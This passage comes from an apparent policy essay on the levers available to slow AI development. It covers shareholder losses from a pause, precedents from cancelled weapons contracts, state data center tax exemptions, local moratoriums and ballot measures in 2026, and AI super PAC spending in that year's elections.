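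In *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies* (2022), Gregor Semieniuk and colleagues estimated the profits that 43,439 oil and gas production sites would lose if investors came to expect stricter climate policy. They then traced the ownership of each site through a network of 1.8 million companies to find who would bear the losses, which had a present value of more than $1 trillion. Most fell on private investors, overwhelmingly in rich countries. A substantial part reached them through pension funds and other funds, and the savers who owned a site often lived in another country.

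In a 2023 follow-up, Semieniuk and a partly different group found that the richest tenth of Americans would bear about two-thirds of the American losses. Many people had pension savings, but most of them owned little.

Share ownership in the United States is very unequal, and ownership of AI shares is probably just as unequal. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances, 58 percent of American families owned shares, directly or through funds, with a median holding of about $52,000. But in mid-2025 the richest tenth held about 87 percent of the shares and mutual funds that households owned outside workplace pensions, and the poorer half held about 1 percent.

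Ordinary savers own AI companies mainly through index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list in proportion to each company's value. JPMorgan estimated in late 2025 that 30 AI-linked companies made up about 44 percent of the S&P 500, the list that the most popular American funds follow. Some people also bought shares directly in Anthropic's IPO, where the company set aside up to 20 percent for small investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*).

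A family with $52,000 in an S&P 500 fund would therefore have about $23,000 in AI-linked companies. If those shares fell by 17 percent, as in the two-year delay, the family would lose about $3,900. If they fell by 74 percent, it would lose about $17,000. The second figure is too high, because Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft would still have their other businesses. Even the $3,900 loss is several times the $600 that a saver with $100,000 might lose through a pension fund's AI debt.

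A stock market crash is also much easier to notice than a bad loan inside a pension fund. If the market crashed on the day a president announced a pause, people with retirement accounts would see the loss within days and know the cause. Even without organising, they could give the industry the "unsought" influence that Eisenhower warned about, because such a crash would be hard to ignore.

However, these savers have very little say in what the companies do. At Anthropic, the founders hold a single special share with 50.1 percent of the stockholders' votes, according to the company's *Form S-1* (2026). The company must also legally balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose, so it could accept a costly limit without necessarily failing in its duty to stockholders.

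### What the government owed the weapons makers

Weapons contractors were better protected against cancellation than AI companies are. Under a standard clause in American military contracts, the government can end a contract at any time, but it has to pay the contractor's costs so far, a reasonable profit on finished work, and the cost of settling with subcontractors. It doesn't pay the profits the contractor expected from later orders.

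The government also owned many of the plants. Rockwell assembled the B-1 at Air Force Plant 42 in Palmdale, California, and ran Rocky Flats for the government, so it did not have to write off either site when production stopped. The Pentagon often paid contractors in installments as they worked, which meant they had less of their own money at risk than the size of a program suggests.

The protection had limits. In 1991 the Pentagon cancelled the A-12, a stealth attack plane for the Navy, and blamed the failure on its makers, McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics. The Pentagon refused to pay the usual termination costs and demanded about $1.35 billion back. The legal case lasted until 2014.

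A contractor whose weapon was cancelled lost its future profits but usually recovered most of what it had already spent. An AI company facing a pause could lose both. Nobody has promised to buy back its data centers, and American courts rarely make the government pay when a regulation lowers the value of a business. AI companies therefore have more reason to resist, per dollar invested, than Rockwell had. The government could reduce this incentive by promising to cover termination costs, though that could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

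### Why a pause might cost less

A pause that applied to every AI company would also save them money. If the hypothetical company could cut $10 billion a year from its training budget during two flat years, its value would fall by about 13.5 percent instead of 17. To break even, it would have to save about $50 billion a year, five times its cash flow. Savings that large would be implausible for an ordinary business, but less so for AI developers, which spend most of what they take in, much of it on models they haven't released.

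A company that stopped alone would save the same money but might lose its customers to a rival with a better model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic will do little of the slowing down it has called for unless the rest of the industry slows down too. That position makes financial sense for the company, whatever its other motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race when it began calling for a slowdown.

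A general pause might not protect the leader for long, though. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If a pause banned only models more capable than the best existing ones, trailing companies could keep training until they caught up. Customers could then choose among several equally good models, and prices would fall. Price cuts and discounts already reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, and Damodaran notes that some business customers had moved to cheaper open models. But new companies would struggle to raise money for a technology they weren't allowed to improve.

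Unlike a stranded oil well, training chips would still be useful during a pause, because they could run existing models. Businesses are still learning to use those models, so revenue might keep growing for a while, which would make "two flat years" too pessimistic. The chips might even stay useful for longer, because no new model would need faster ones. A pause would reduce expected growth more than the value of the equipment. Shareholders have paid mostly for that growth, so the chips' remaining value will reassure Anthropic's lenders more than its shareholders.

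The stock market could also fall without a pause. Before Anthropic's IPO, investors were already asking whether AI valuations had risen too far, and Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at Brooks Macdonald, called the opening valuation "too rich for our tastes" (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*).

If investors decided that the invented company would grow by only 4 percent a year, with or without a pause, its value would drop to $130 billion. Two years without growth would then cost shareholders only another $9 billion, compared with $84 billion when they expected 40 percent growth. With almost 90 percent less to lose, shareholders would have much less reason to pay for a campaign against a pause, and the company would find it harder to fund one with its own shares.

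A crash could also make the companies fight harder. A company that owed $100 billion would have only $30 billion of value left for its shareholders, so losing another $9 billion would wipe out 30% of their stake and start to worry its lenders. Officials who had just watched retirement accounts shrink might refuse to do anything that could shrink them again. Campaigners would probably do best after a fall that lowered expectations without leaving the developers close to bankruptcy.

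## Public money in a privately financed industry: data center tax exemptions

A fall in share prices could slow AI development, but campaigners have little control over the stock market. They also have no equivalent of the yearly votes on funding the MX missile. Companies pay for data centers with private money, so legislators cannot stop the buildout by removing it from a budget.

Governments help with the cost of data centers, mainly through tax breaks. Most states exempt large data centers from sales tax on their equipment. AutoInformed summarizes cost figures from Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies. The latest figures for Georgia, Virginia, Ohio and Texas add up to about $7.3 billion a year, some of it in local taxes. That is about 1 percent of the four hyperscalers' planned capital spending for 2026.

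The federal government helps through the income tax. A 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of servers in the first year instead of over several years (Robinson 2026, *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*). The rule covers most business equipment, so manufacturers and airlines would join AI companies in opposing any attempt to repeal it.

A weapons program runs out of money if Congress does nothing, but a data center tax exemption continues until it expires or a legislature repeals it. Georgia's exemption runs until 2033 and Virginia's until 2035. Early repeal usually requires the support of both chambers and the governor, so the industry can usually block it by winning over any one of them.

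### How the exemptions work

Texas exempts a data center from its 6.25 percent state sales tax for 10 to 15 years if the owner creates a minimum number of jobs and invests enough, typically at least $200 million over five years. The exemption covers electricity as well as servers. Georgia requires much less in small counties, where an investment of $25 million and five jobs can be enough.

Many exemptions also cover replacement equipment. According to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026), data centers typically replace their equipment about every five years, so the state keeps giving up revenue long after construction ends. In fiscal 2025 the exemption saved 56 operators $1.94 billion, and they reported 1,610 new jobs. That is about $1.2 million per new job, not counting construction work or existing jobs.

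The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Texas had audited only 20 of its 138 qualified data centers and found that six had broken their promises, at least four of them by creating too few jobs. Those companies have to repay the tax. Local governments in Texas are also giving up more than $1 billion in property tax. Cobler and Keemahill (2026), in *Texas local governments giving up more than $1 billion to data centers*, found 53 local agreements that guaranteed a total of 465 jobs, and about half of the agreements required none.

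Some tax experts object to calling the exemptions subsidies. Walczak (2026), in *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions*, points out that states have traditionally exempted the machinery and raw materials that businesses use to make things. Taxing them makes the tax "pyramid." For example, a tax on servers raises the price of computing, a shop that buys computing raises its own prices, and its customers pay sales tax on a price that already includes tax. This is a good argument for exempting every company's equipment, but a weaker one for exempting a $200 million data center while taxing a small firm's computers.

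These exemptions usually have no limit, so the cost depends on how much the companies buy. Ohio expected to lose $136 million in fiscal 2025 but actually lost nearly $1.6 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Good Jobs First puts the cost in Texas at nearly $3.3 billion. That appears to be a two-year projection for 2028 and 2029, which Texas Policy Research's *Texas Senate Lawmakers Reexamine Data Center Tax Breaks* attributes to the state comptroller. The original estimate for 2014 and 2015 was $14.6 million.

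### The states' change of mind

Legislators have become much less eager to offer new tax breaks. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) reviewed data center bills, nearly all of them from the states. In the first set, which covered several years up to the summer of 2025, about 98 of 308 bills (32 percent) created or increased incentives. In the 2026 legislatures, about 54 of 473 (11 percent) did so. By the end of July, 47 of the newer bills and resolutions had passed. Nine of those curtailed incentives and only two increased them, both in April 2025.

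The drop probably overstates how much states have changed their minds, because those that already had an exemption didn't need to propose one. Forty states subsidize data centers in some way, according to *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026) by CBPP, a think tank that favors repeal. In 2026, at least 25 states considered bills to repeal or restrict the subsidies. Eight passed such bills, but only Maine repealed all of its subsidies.

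Ohio's legislature voted in 2025 to end the state's sales-tax exemption for data centers, but Governor Mike DeWine vetoed the repeal, according to News 5 Cleveland's *DeWine halts new sales-tax breaks for data centers*. In May 2026, with the cost far above the forecast, he stopped accepting new applications. DeWine still thought the data centers had been worth it. The state chamber of commerce and labor unions warned that Ohio would lose investment to other states.

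Virginia came closest to a fight like those over weapons budgets. Its Senate tried to end the exemption through the state budget, which had to pass, much as Congress used a spending bill to stop nuclear tests in 1992. Governor Abigail Spanberger opposed the repeal, and the budget stalled for months. In June lawmakers kept the exemption and taxed data centers' electricity instead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026).

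Other states also reached partial results (MultiState, 2026; GeekWire, 2026; EY, 2026; Direct Message News, *Pennsylvania is on track to forgo close to $2 billion by 2031*, 2026).

| State | What happened in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Stopped taking applications until mid-2029; the governor had wanted full repeal | MultiState |
| Illinois | Governor paused incentives from July 1 | MultiState |
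| Washington | Ended the break for refurbishing existing data centers but kept it for new ones | GeekWire |
| North Carolina | Ended the exemption for electricity but kept it for equipment | EY |
| Pennsylvania | Both chambers passed repeal language in June, but it had not reached the governor by mid-September | Direct Message News |

A pause on applications mostly affects future projects, while Washington's change affects existing data centers each time they replace their servers. Governor Bob Ferguson now wants to end the exemption for new data centers too.

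The largest test will come in Texas, where the legislature meets in January 2027. Outgoing governor Greg Abbott promised to work to repeal the exemption, and Gina Hinojosa, who beat him in November, called for a moratorium on data centers until legislators could pass restrictions. Warner and Thornton (2026), lawyers who followed a Senate hearing on the exemption in July, expect existing projects' use of it to be a target as well.

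### Other things governments control

Federal and state governments have several other ways to make AI development harder:

- Federal contracts: In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Congress does vote on this money every year, but $200 million is only about a day's revenue for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate.
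- Power connections and tariffs, the rates that utilities charge: Abbott told Texas regulators to make data centers pay for their own connections and electrical infrastructure.
- Environmental permits: New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, halted new data centers of 50 megawatts or more for a year while officials prepare an environmental impact statement, according to Thomson Reuters (2026).
- Federal land: In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centers, including Oak Ridge and Savannah River, which both do nuclear weapons work. Developers that can't use federal land can look for private land.
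- Export licences for chips: In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Refusing a licence keeps chips out of one country but may leave more for buyers elsewhere.

Withholding a permit or power connection can stop a particular project, while a tax can stop only one that was barely profitable. But some developers are avoiding the wait for a power connection by building their own gas turbines.

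### What a project would pay without the exemption

A 6 percent sales tax on $10 billion of computing equipment is $600 million. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that such equipment makes up roughly two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, so the whole project would cost about $15 billion and the tax would add 4 percent. Operators reported to Virginia that they invested $48.6 billion in fiscal 2025 and saved $1.94 billion from the exemption, which is also 4 percent of their investment.

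TechRadar's *A torrent of states are repealing data center tax exemptions* (2026) cites a higher estimate, from The Information, that costs could rise by 7 percent or more. That is plausible for equipment alone where local sales taxes apply on top of the state's, but too high for the total cost of most projects.

The federal government would also absorb some of the $600 million, because a profitable company could deduct the sales tax along with the price of the servers. At the 21 percent corporate tax rate, the deduction would reduce the net cost to $474 million. But the company would owe sales tax again whenever it replaced the servers.

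A delay of a few months could cost a data center's owners as much as the tax. If a finished $15 billion data center is worth what it cost to build, and its owners discount future income at 12 percent a year, a four-month wait for a power connection reduces its value by about $560 million. Residents who delay a project by six months may therefore hurt its finances more than a legislature that repeals its tax break.

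### Fewer data centers, or data centers somewhere else?

Economists who study tax breaks try to estimate how much construction would not have happened "but for" the incentive. In 2019 Virginia's legislative auditors put the figure at 90 percent, and a 2022 Georgia study used the same figure because no better estimate was available. Justice and Shepherd (2025) had much better data, including records of 34 Georgia projects and a database of data centers in all 50 states. In *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, they estimated that only 30 percent of recent construction in Georgia was due to the exemption.

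These estimates lead to opposite conclusions about whether an exemption pays for itself. Assuming that the exemption attracted 90 percent of the investment, Virginia's tax department calculated that the state and its localities would have been nearly $1.3 billion worse off without it on two years of investment. With Georgia's estimate of 30 percent, the same calculation makes them about $3.9 billion better off without it. Georgia's estimate may not fit Virginia, but the exemption loses money if more than about a quarter of the investment would have come anyway. A legislator can therefore favor repeal on budget grounds without having any view on AI.

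For someone who wants to slow AI, even 30 percent is too optimistic, because these studies measure where companies build. A data center that goes to Tennessee instead of Georgia counts as a loss to Georgia, but it can still train the same models.

Companies planning data centers in South Dakota responded differently when the state refused to offer a tax break. News From The States reported that one company's plans were unchanged. Another developer, Applied Digital, decided to let its land agreement lapse and said almost any nearby state would make more sense, though it also said the availability of energy could determine whether the project went ahead.

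If every state ended its exemption, companies couldn't avoid the tax by building in another state. If they then built all their data centers in the United States and kept their total spending the same, a 4 percent rise in costs would reduce construction by about 4 percent. The four largest companies increased their capital spending by 84 percent in a year, and at that rate they would make up the difference in less than a month.

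Smaller developers would have more trouble. If the owners of a $15 billion project had put in $3 billion of their own money and borrowed the rest, an unexpected $600 million tax bill would equal a fifth of their stake. Some of those projects might fail. But repeal in one state would mostly move data centers elsewhere, and repeal in every state would probably slow the buildout only slightly.

Public money is an incentive for AI companies, and they can replace it with private money. The MX missile contractors had no customer other than the government. If Texas ended its data center exemption, however, a company buying $10 billion of servers would owe the state $625 million in sales tax and could still install them.

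A state could keep the exemption but attach conditions to it, as Congress does with a rider. The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) suggested this as a way to address energy use and effects on neighbors, since about 90 percent of the state's data center industry claims the exemption. But a company has reason to accept a condition only if complying costs less than the tax. Pausing training would cost an AI developer far more, so the developer would pay the tax and keep training.

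## Local votes and moratoriums against data centers in 2026

In 2026, residents of nearly every state were trying to delay data centers, and a delay can cost the owners more than losing a tax break. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs that tracks these campaigns, reported in *Q1 2026* that local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth about $130 billion from January through March. The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*.

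The number of opposition groups more than doubled in the same three months, from 396 to 833, in every state except Hawaii. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that Data Center Watch found only ten more groups in the second quarter. Data Center Watch also found 45 blocked or delayed projects worth $68 billion, more than half of the large projects it began tracking that quarter.

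### What counts as blocked

Data Center Watch's earlier report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covers about two years up to March 2025. It defines a project as blocked if local authorities refuse permission or the developer withdraws in response to opposition. A project is delayed if a lawsuit, a longer review or a temporary refusal has disrupted the schedule but the developer is still seeking approval. Of the $64 billion, $46 billion was only delayed.

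The other $18 billion was in blocked projects, but developers later proposed new versions of some of them. The developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion project west of Phoenix in May 2024, after residents pressed officials not to rezone the land. In August it announced a similar project nearby, with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch still counts the first project as blocked because it treats a new proposal on a different site as a separate project. Another company, DC Blox, withdrew a $500 million plan near Richmond, Virginia, and returned with a smaller building on the same site. Without the Tract and DC Blox projects, the blocked projects were worth about $3.3 billion, or 5 percent of the $64 billion.

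The proportions may have changed since then. Data Center Watch sells its project lists for 2026, so outsiders can't easily check how much of the $130 billion has reappeared elsewhere. It warns against blaming a delay on opposition alone, because projects also wait for power, equipment and customers. Another research firm, Sightline, had only nine canceled projects in its database in February, although more than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 were late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

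### Councils that fear their voters

Local authorities make most permitting decisions, and their members live near the people who object. In Matthews, North Carolina, a suburb of Charlotte, a proposed data center would have paid for half the city's budget. Fortune (2026) reports that residents packed the town meetings and that Mayor John Higdon put the emails, texts and calls at "999 to one against". He told the developers the vote against them would be unanimous, and they took the project off the agenda. He was sure that anyone who voted for it would have lost their seat.

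Higdon had reason to think so. In November 2024 voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed every council member who had supported an Amazon data center. A year earlier, voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials over a $100 million project, and the new board canceled the project the next month.

These campaigns fit Olson's theory well, because neighbors can see who doesn't show up. One suburb filled its meetings over one data center, while about two dozen people came to the protest against AI outside the San Francisco software conference.

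Some places now restrict data centers before anyone proposes one there. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) gives several examples. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota. Independence County, Arkansas, which had no specific proposal, banned new data centers through 2031 because of concerns about its water supply.

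Developers have started to sue over local resistance, with some early success, according to TechRadar. Opponents also sue, and they can benefit even from a case they lose if it delays construction, whereas a developer has to win before it can build. At least three suits held up a $24.7 billion complex in Prince William County, Virginia, although a judge dismissed one of them.

### New York's one-year pause

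On July 14, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first statewide moratorium on data center construction, which halts new data centers of 50 megawatts or more for one year. Existing data centers can keep running, and developers can still build smaller ones.

Hochul acted by executive order. According to *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026), lawmakers in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills, but only the bills in Maine and New York reached a governor's desk, and neither governor signed. An executive order is quicker than a law but weaker, because a governor can usually withdraw it without a vote.

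New York isn't among the four states where the hyperscalers plan to spend the most, which are Texas, Virginia, Indiana and Ohio, according to Industrial Info. The industry was more worried that other places would copy New York. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at a lobbying firm, told Long and Webb that developers now had to assume a pause could happen anywhere. Caleb Max, who runs an AI trade association, said that if the industry didn't start solving the problem quickly, "it's going to get a lot worse."

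### The freeze in Texas

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data center construction, expects Texas to provide nearly 30 percent of new American capacity in 2028.

On August 3, Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican running for re-election, paused grid connections for data centers and ordered an audit of the requests. Developers had asked ERCOT, the state's grid operator, for more than 410 gigawatts, about five times the highest demand it had ever met. SemiAnalysis considered about 311 gigawatts of that speculative, according to 李's Chinese summary of its research, *SemiAnalysis：半数2026年美国数据中心将取消？*. Data Center Richness' *5 Notable Data Center Links, Aug 8 2026* (2026) notes that some data center operators thought the audit could help filter for quality. Serious developers benefit if the state removes weak projects ahead of them in the queue.

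On September 21, Texas also froze permits from its environmental agency, according to the SemiAnalysis article *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026). Some developers install gas turbines instead of waiting for a grid connection, and those turbines need air permits, so the freeze closed the main way around the first pause.

*Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that two advocacy groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott's order. These could represent far fewer than 35 data centers, since one project may need several permits, but they suggest that the pause was less strict than it sounded.

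Texas resumed environmental permitting in November, after Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, so the freeze lasted ten weeks at most. Before the election, Barkin and colleagues couldn't say how long the freeze would last, but they thought some projects could absorb the delay if permitting restarted around December 10.

A longer freeze may follow, since Hinojosa has proposed a moratorium that would last until the legislature protects household electricity bills, gives communities a say and ends the tax exemption. The regular session runs from January 12 to May 31, 2027, and new rules might not take effect until late summer. If she stopped permits when she took office in January and waited for those rules, the freeze would last about seven months.

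### Forty of 41 measures

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers. They chose restriction in 40, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, including data centers.

Ohio had 21 of the measures. The cities of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned all data centers. The 25-megawatt limit allows a small data center that serves local businesses, but a typical AI training campus draws about eight times as much power.

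Opponents' 40 wins in 41 votes are remarkable, but they are better evidence of opinion in these towns than of how much companies can build. Opponents tend to get measures onto the ballot where they are already strong. Some of the votes, including some in Illinois and the one in New Jersey, were only advisory. Ohio has more than 2,000 cities, villages and townships, so even if each of its measures covered a different place, about 99 percent of those places held no vote.

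A statewide pause would be harder to avoid than a local one, and it has become plausible in Ohio. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. Both major candidates for governor supported a pause, according to Barkin and colleagues.

### Why 300 moratoriums delayed three projects

By October, more than 300 local moratoriums covered areas with about 21 gigawatts of planned data centers. SemiAnalysis checked them project by project and concluded that they would probably delay only three projects, totaling about 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. These figures exclude the Texas freeze. SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts to open in 2027, so the delayed capacity equals about three weeks of that year's construction.

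Most of the moratoriums miss "the site, the permit, or the timeline", according to Tom's Hardware. A project may already have legal protection from new rules, or it may not need the affected permit until after the moratorium ends. About three-quarters of the capacity due in the 20 largest states in 2027 was already under construction by November, so a rule about new applications would not affect it.

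The audit doesn't contradict Data Center Watch's count, because the two measure different things. Data Center Watch counts a project as blocked if a council refuses to rezone a single site or the developer gives up before the vote. SemiAnalysis examined only how the moratoriums would affect capacity it expected companies to build. 李 reports that many of the defeated projects had no land, equipment or grid agreement, so SemiAnalysis had never included them in its forecast.

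Industrial Info lists 2,441 American data centers, worth $2.48 trillion, that are due to start construction between 2026 and 2028. In the first half of 2026, opponents blocked or delayed projects worth $198 billion, equal to about 8 percent of that total.

Dollar values are a poor guide to computing power, though. A 300-megawatt proposal in Midlothian, Virginia, was valued at $3 billion, or $10 billion per gigawatt. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for a fully equipped AI campus works out to about $41 billion per gigawatt, mostly because of the chips. The $130 billion from the first quarter could therefore represent between 3 and 13 gigawatts.

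Both organizations have a commercial interest in this debate. 10a Labs gains customers if companies think opposition is dangerous, and SemiAnalysis has spent much of the year defending its own high forecasts. But other evidence supports SemiAnalysis on construction so far. Data center capacity under construction in the main North American markets reached a record 7.5 gigawatts in the first half of 2026, up almost 25 percent in a year, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*, which reports a property firm's figures.

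Individual projects can still be delayed for years. 李 reports that an Oracle data center in New Mexico slipped from 2026 to 2029 because of trouble with its gas pipeline and emissions permits. Neither count can include the projects that developers never proposed because they expected to lose.

SemiAnalysis had become more worried by November. It expects the United States to add 62.2 gigawatts of capacity in 2028, and companies haven't started building most of it. Barkin and colleagues looked at ten states that had large 2028 plans and were electing governors. Nine of the 20 major-party nominees wanted a pause on new construction, and the other 11 wanted conditions. If a nominee who wanted a pause won in every state where one was running, about 30 gigawatts of planned 2028 capacity would be exposed to a pause. If the less restrictive nominee won in every state, 5.7 gigawatts would be exposed.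 The actual delays would be smaller, but even 5.7 gigawatts is more than twice what 300 local moratoriums were likely to delay.

### Bills, water and noise

Most opponents of data centers have local concerns about electricity bills, water, noise, property values and the loss of open land. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident in one of these disputes, expected utility customers to pay for new infrastructure. "It doesn't go to the developer," she said of the cost, according to Fortune (2026).

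Some people also object to what the data centers are used for. Many fear that AI will take their jobs, according to 金融界's *美国数据中心建设遭遇民间抵制，二季度680亿美元项目受阻* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. Developers can't address this fear as they can almost every other complaint.

| Objection | What a developer can offer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Higher electricity bills | Pay for grid upgrades or give households credits | Barkin and colleagues |
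| Water use | Cooling systems that reuse water | TechSpot |
| Noise and appearance | A smaller building, farther from homes | Data Center Watch |
| Secret negotiations | An end to non-disclosure agreements | Barkin and colleagues |
| AI replacing workers | Nothing that still lets it run the AI | 金融界 |

These offers don't always work. A developer that brings its own power plant, for example, may attract new opponents of the plant. But a resident who only wants lower bills has no reason to keep fighting a company that agrees to pay them, and the data center can still be used to train the same models. SemiAnalysis is much less concerned about governors who want conditions than about those who want a pause, because conditions give developers a way to get approval.

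Campaigners for an AI pause therefore can't count these residents as supporters. But they can still benefit from the local fights, because a farmer who stops a data center over groundwater delays new computing capacity whatever he thinks of AI. Opponents of the MX missile benefited in the same way from ranchers who objected only to the shelters.

The alliance crosses party lines too. In Data Center Watch's early report, 55 percent of the local politicians who had publicly opposed large projects were Republicans. That makes it harder for either party to dismiss the issue, but the politicians often had different reasons for their opposition. Republicans more often complained about tax breaks, and Democrats about the environment.

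### The federal moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has tried to connect the local complaints to AI itself. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced a bill to pause data center construction nationwide. After Hochul's order, Sanders told Politico that the country might need to slow down to understand what AI would do to the economy, privacy and children's mental health. He also mentioned "existential threats".

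In June, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backed the idea behind the bill, but most congressional Democrats hadn't joined him by mid-July. Josh Gottheimer, another New Jersey Democrat, said a blanket moratorium would "hand AI over to China". The hyperscalers make a similar argument about competition, and President Trump has said only China would be pleased by the opposition to data centers.

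Nancy Mace, a Republican representative from South Carolina, supported a pause in her state. Most Republicans preferred the voluntary pledges that technology companies signed at the White House in March to buy or build their own power supply. The pledges address the most common complaint about data centers without limiting how many the companies build.

A national pause would fix the main weakness of the local ones, since developers couldn't avoid it by moving to the next county or state, though they could still go abroad. SemiAnalysis expects about 50 gigawatts of new capacity worldwide in 2027 (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel 2026, *Datacenters 2027*), which would put about a quarter of it outside the United States even without a pause. Companies could also keep training new models on the chips they already have. A pause in construction would limit how quickly they could scale up,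 which is a weaker restraint than the pause in training that many AI campaigners want.

### Data centers and weapons sites

No town has the power over AI that Nevada and Utah had over the MX shelters, because a developer that loses in one place can try others, as Tract did within three months.

If nine out of ten towns would refuse a data center, and each decided independently, a developer who asked ten of them would still have a 65 percent chance of at least one approval. Opponents therefore have to win nearly everywhere or persuade a state to decide for all its towns. Real developers have fewer choices than this suggests, because they need land near power lines, water and fiber-optic cable. Each new attempt also takes time, and a customer whose building is late may have trouble finding another, because only 1.4 percent of capacity in the main markets was vacant, according to CBRE.

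Opponents of data centers have an advantage that the ranchers who fought the missile shelters lacked. The ranchers could sue and lobby, but the president and Congress made the final decision. A data center usually needs approval from a local council, and even a president who wants it built has limited control over that vote. Seven council members in a suburb can stop a project worth billions of dollars.

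Data centers have few permanent staff, so they have fewer local defenders than Rocky Flats had. The construction trades gain more, but many of their members travel to the site and don't vote there. A council that rejects a data center rarely faces people who have lost a job.

A town that rejects a data center does lose the tax revenue. Once a data center opens, that revenue may become its best protection against local opposition. Matthews could turn down a data center that would have paid half its budget because the town had never depended on the money. A town that had spent such revenue on schools and police for ten years would find it much harder to give up, even if the data center employed only a few dozen people.

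## AI super PACs in the 2026 elections, compared with defense industry money

State legislatures and Congress can regulate AI models, and in 2026 people with money in AI spent heavily on elections for both. Molly White, a critic of the technology industry who runs a public tracker of this spending, reports in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026) that AI-focused super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. In the 2022 midterms, the whole defense industry gave $34.8 million, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Political Footprint of the Military Industry* (2024).

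### Two networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). The network supports light regulation and a single national standard that would override state AI laws. It spends through two smaller super PACs: Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans.

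Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future, and supports stronger safeguards. It also has an arm for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Its most important backer is Anthropic, which disagrees with OpenAI about regulation and also competes with it for customers, staff and investors.

Anthropic's money is harder to trace than Brockman's. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit connected to the super PACs. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money couldn't be used on elections. But Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that the nonprofit sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy in the second quarter. Nonprofits of this kind generally don't have to name their donors, so outsiders can't tell whose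 money it was. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts the total much higher, at more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors. That figure covers donations, including those to groups that don't disclose their donors, while White counts super PAC spending on congressional races.

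### A method borrowed from crypto

Leading the Future took its method from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies. Fairshake spent heavily to attack candidates who wanted to regulate crypto and to promote friendly candidates in both parties. In 2024 crypto groups spent $40 million on the Ohio Senate race, and the Democrat they opposed, Sherrod Brown, lost his seat. Fairshake quickly took credit. Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that being anti-crypto was "a good way to end your career".

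The method is cheap if legislators believe the threat. Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against its main target in 2026. At that rate, $100 million would cover only 12 House districts, and all 435 would cost about $3.5 billion. But members of Congress don't know which 12 the network would choose, and each can lower the risk by staying quiet about AI. If enough of them do, the network can leave most of its money unspent.

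A threat like this needs an example, preferably a candidate who loses, apparently because of the money. White told NPR that one new member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates (WYSU, *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections*, 2026).

### Alex Bores and the New York primary

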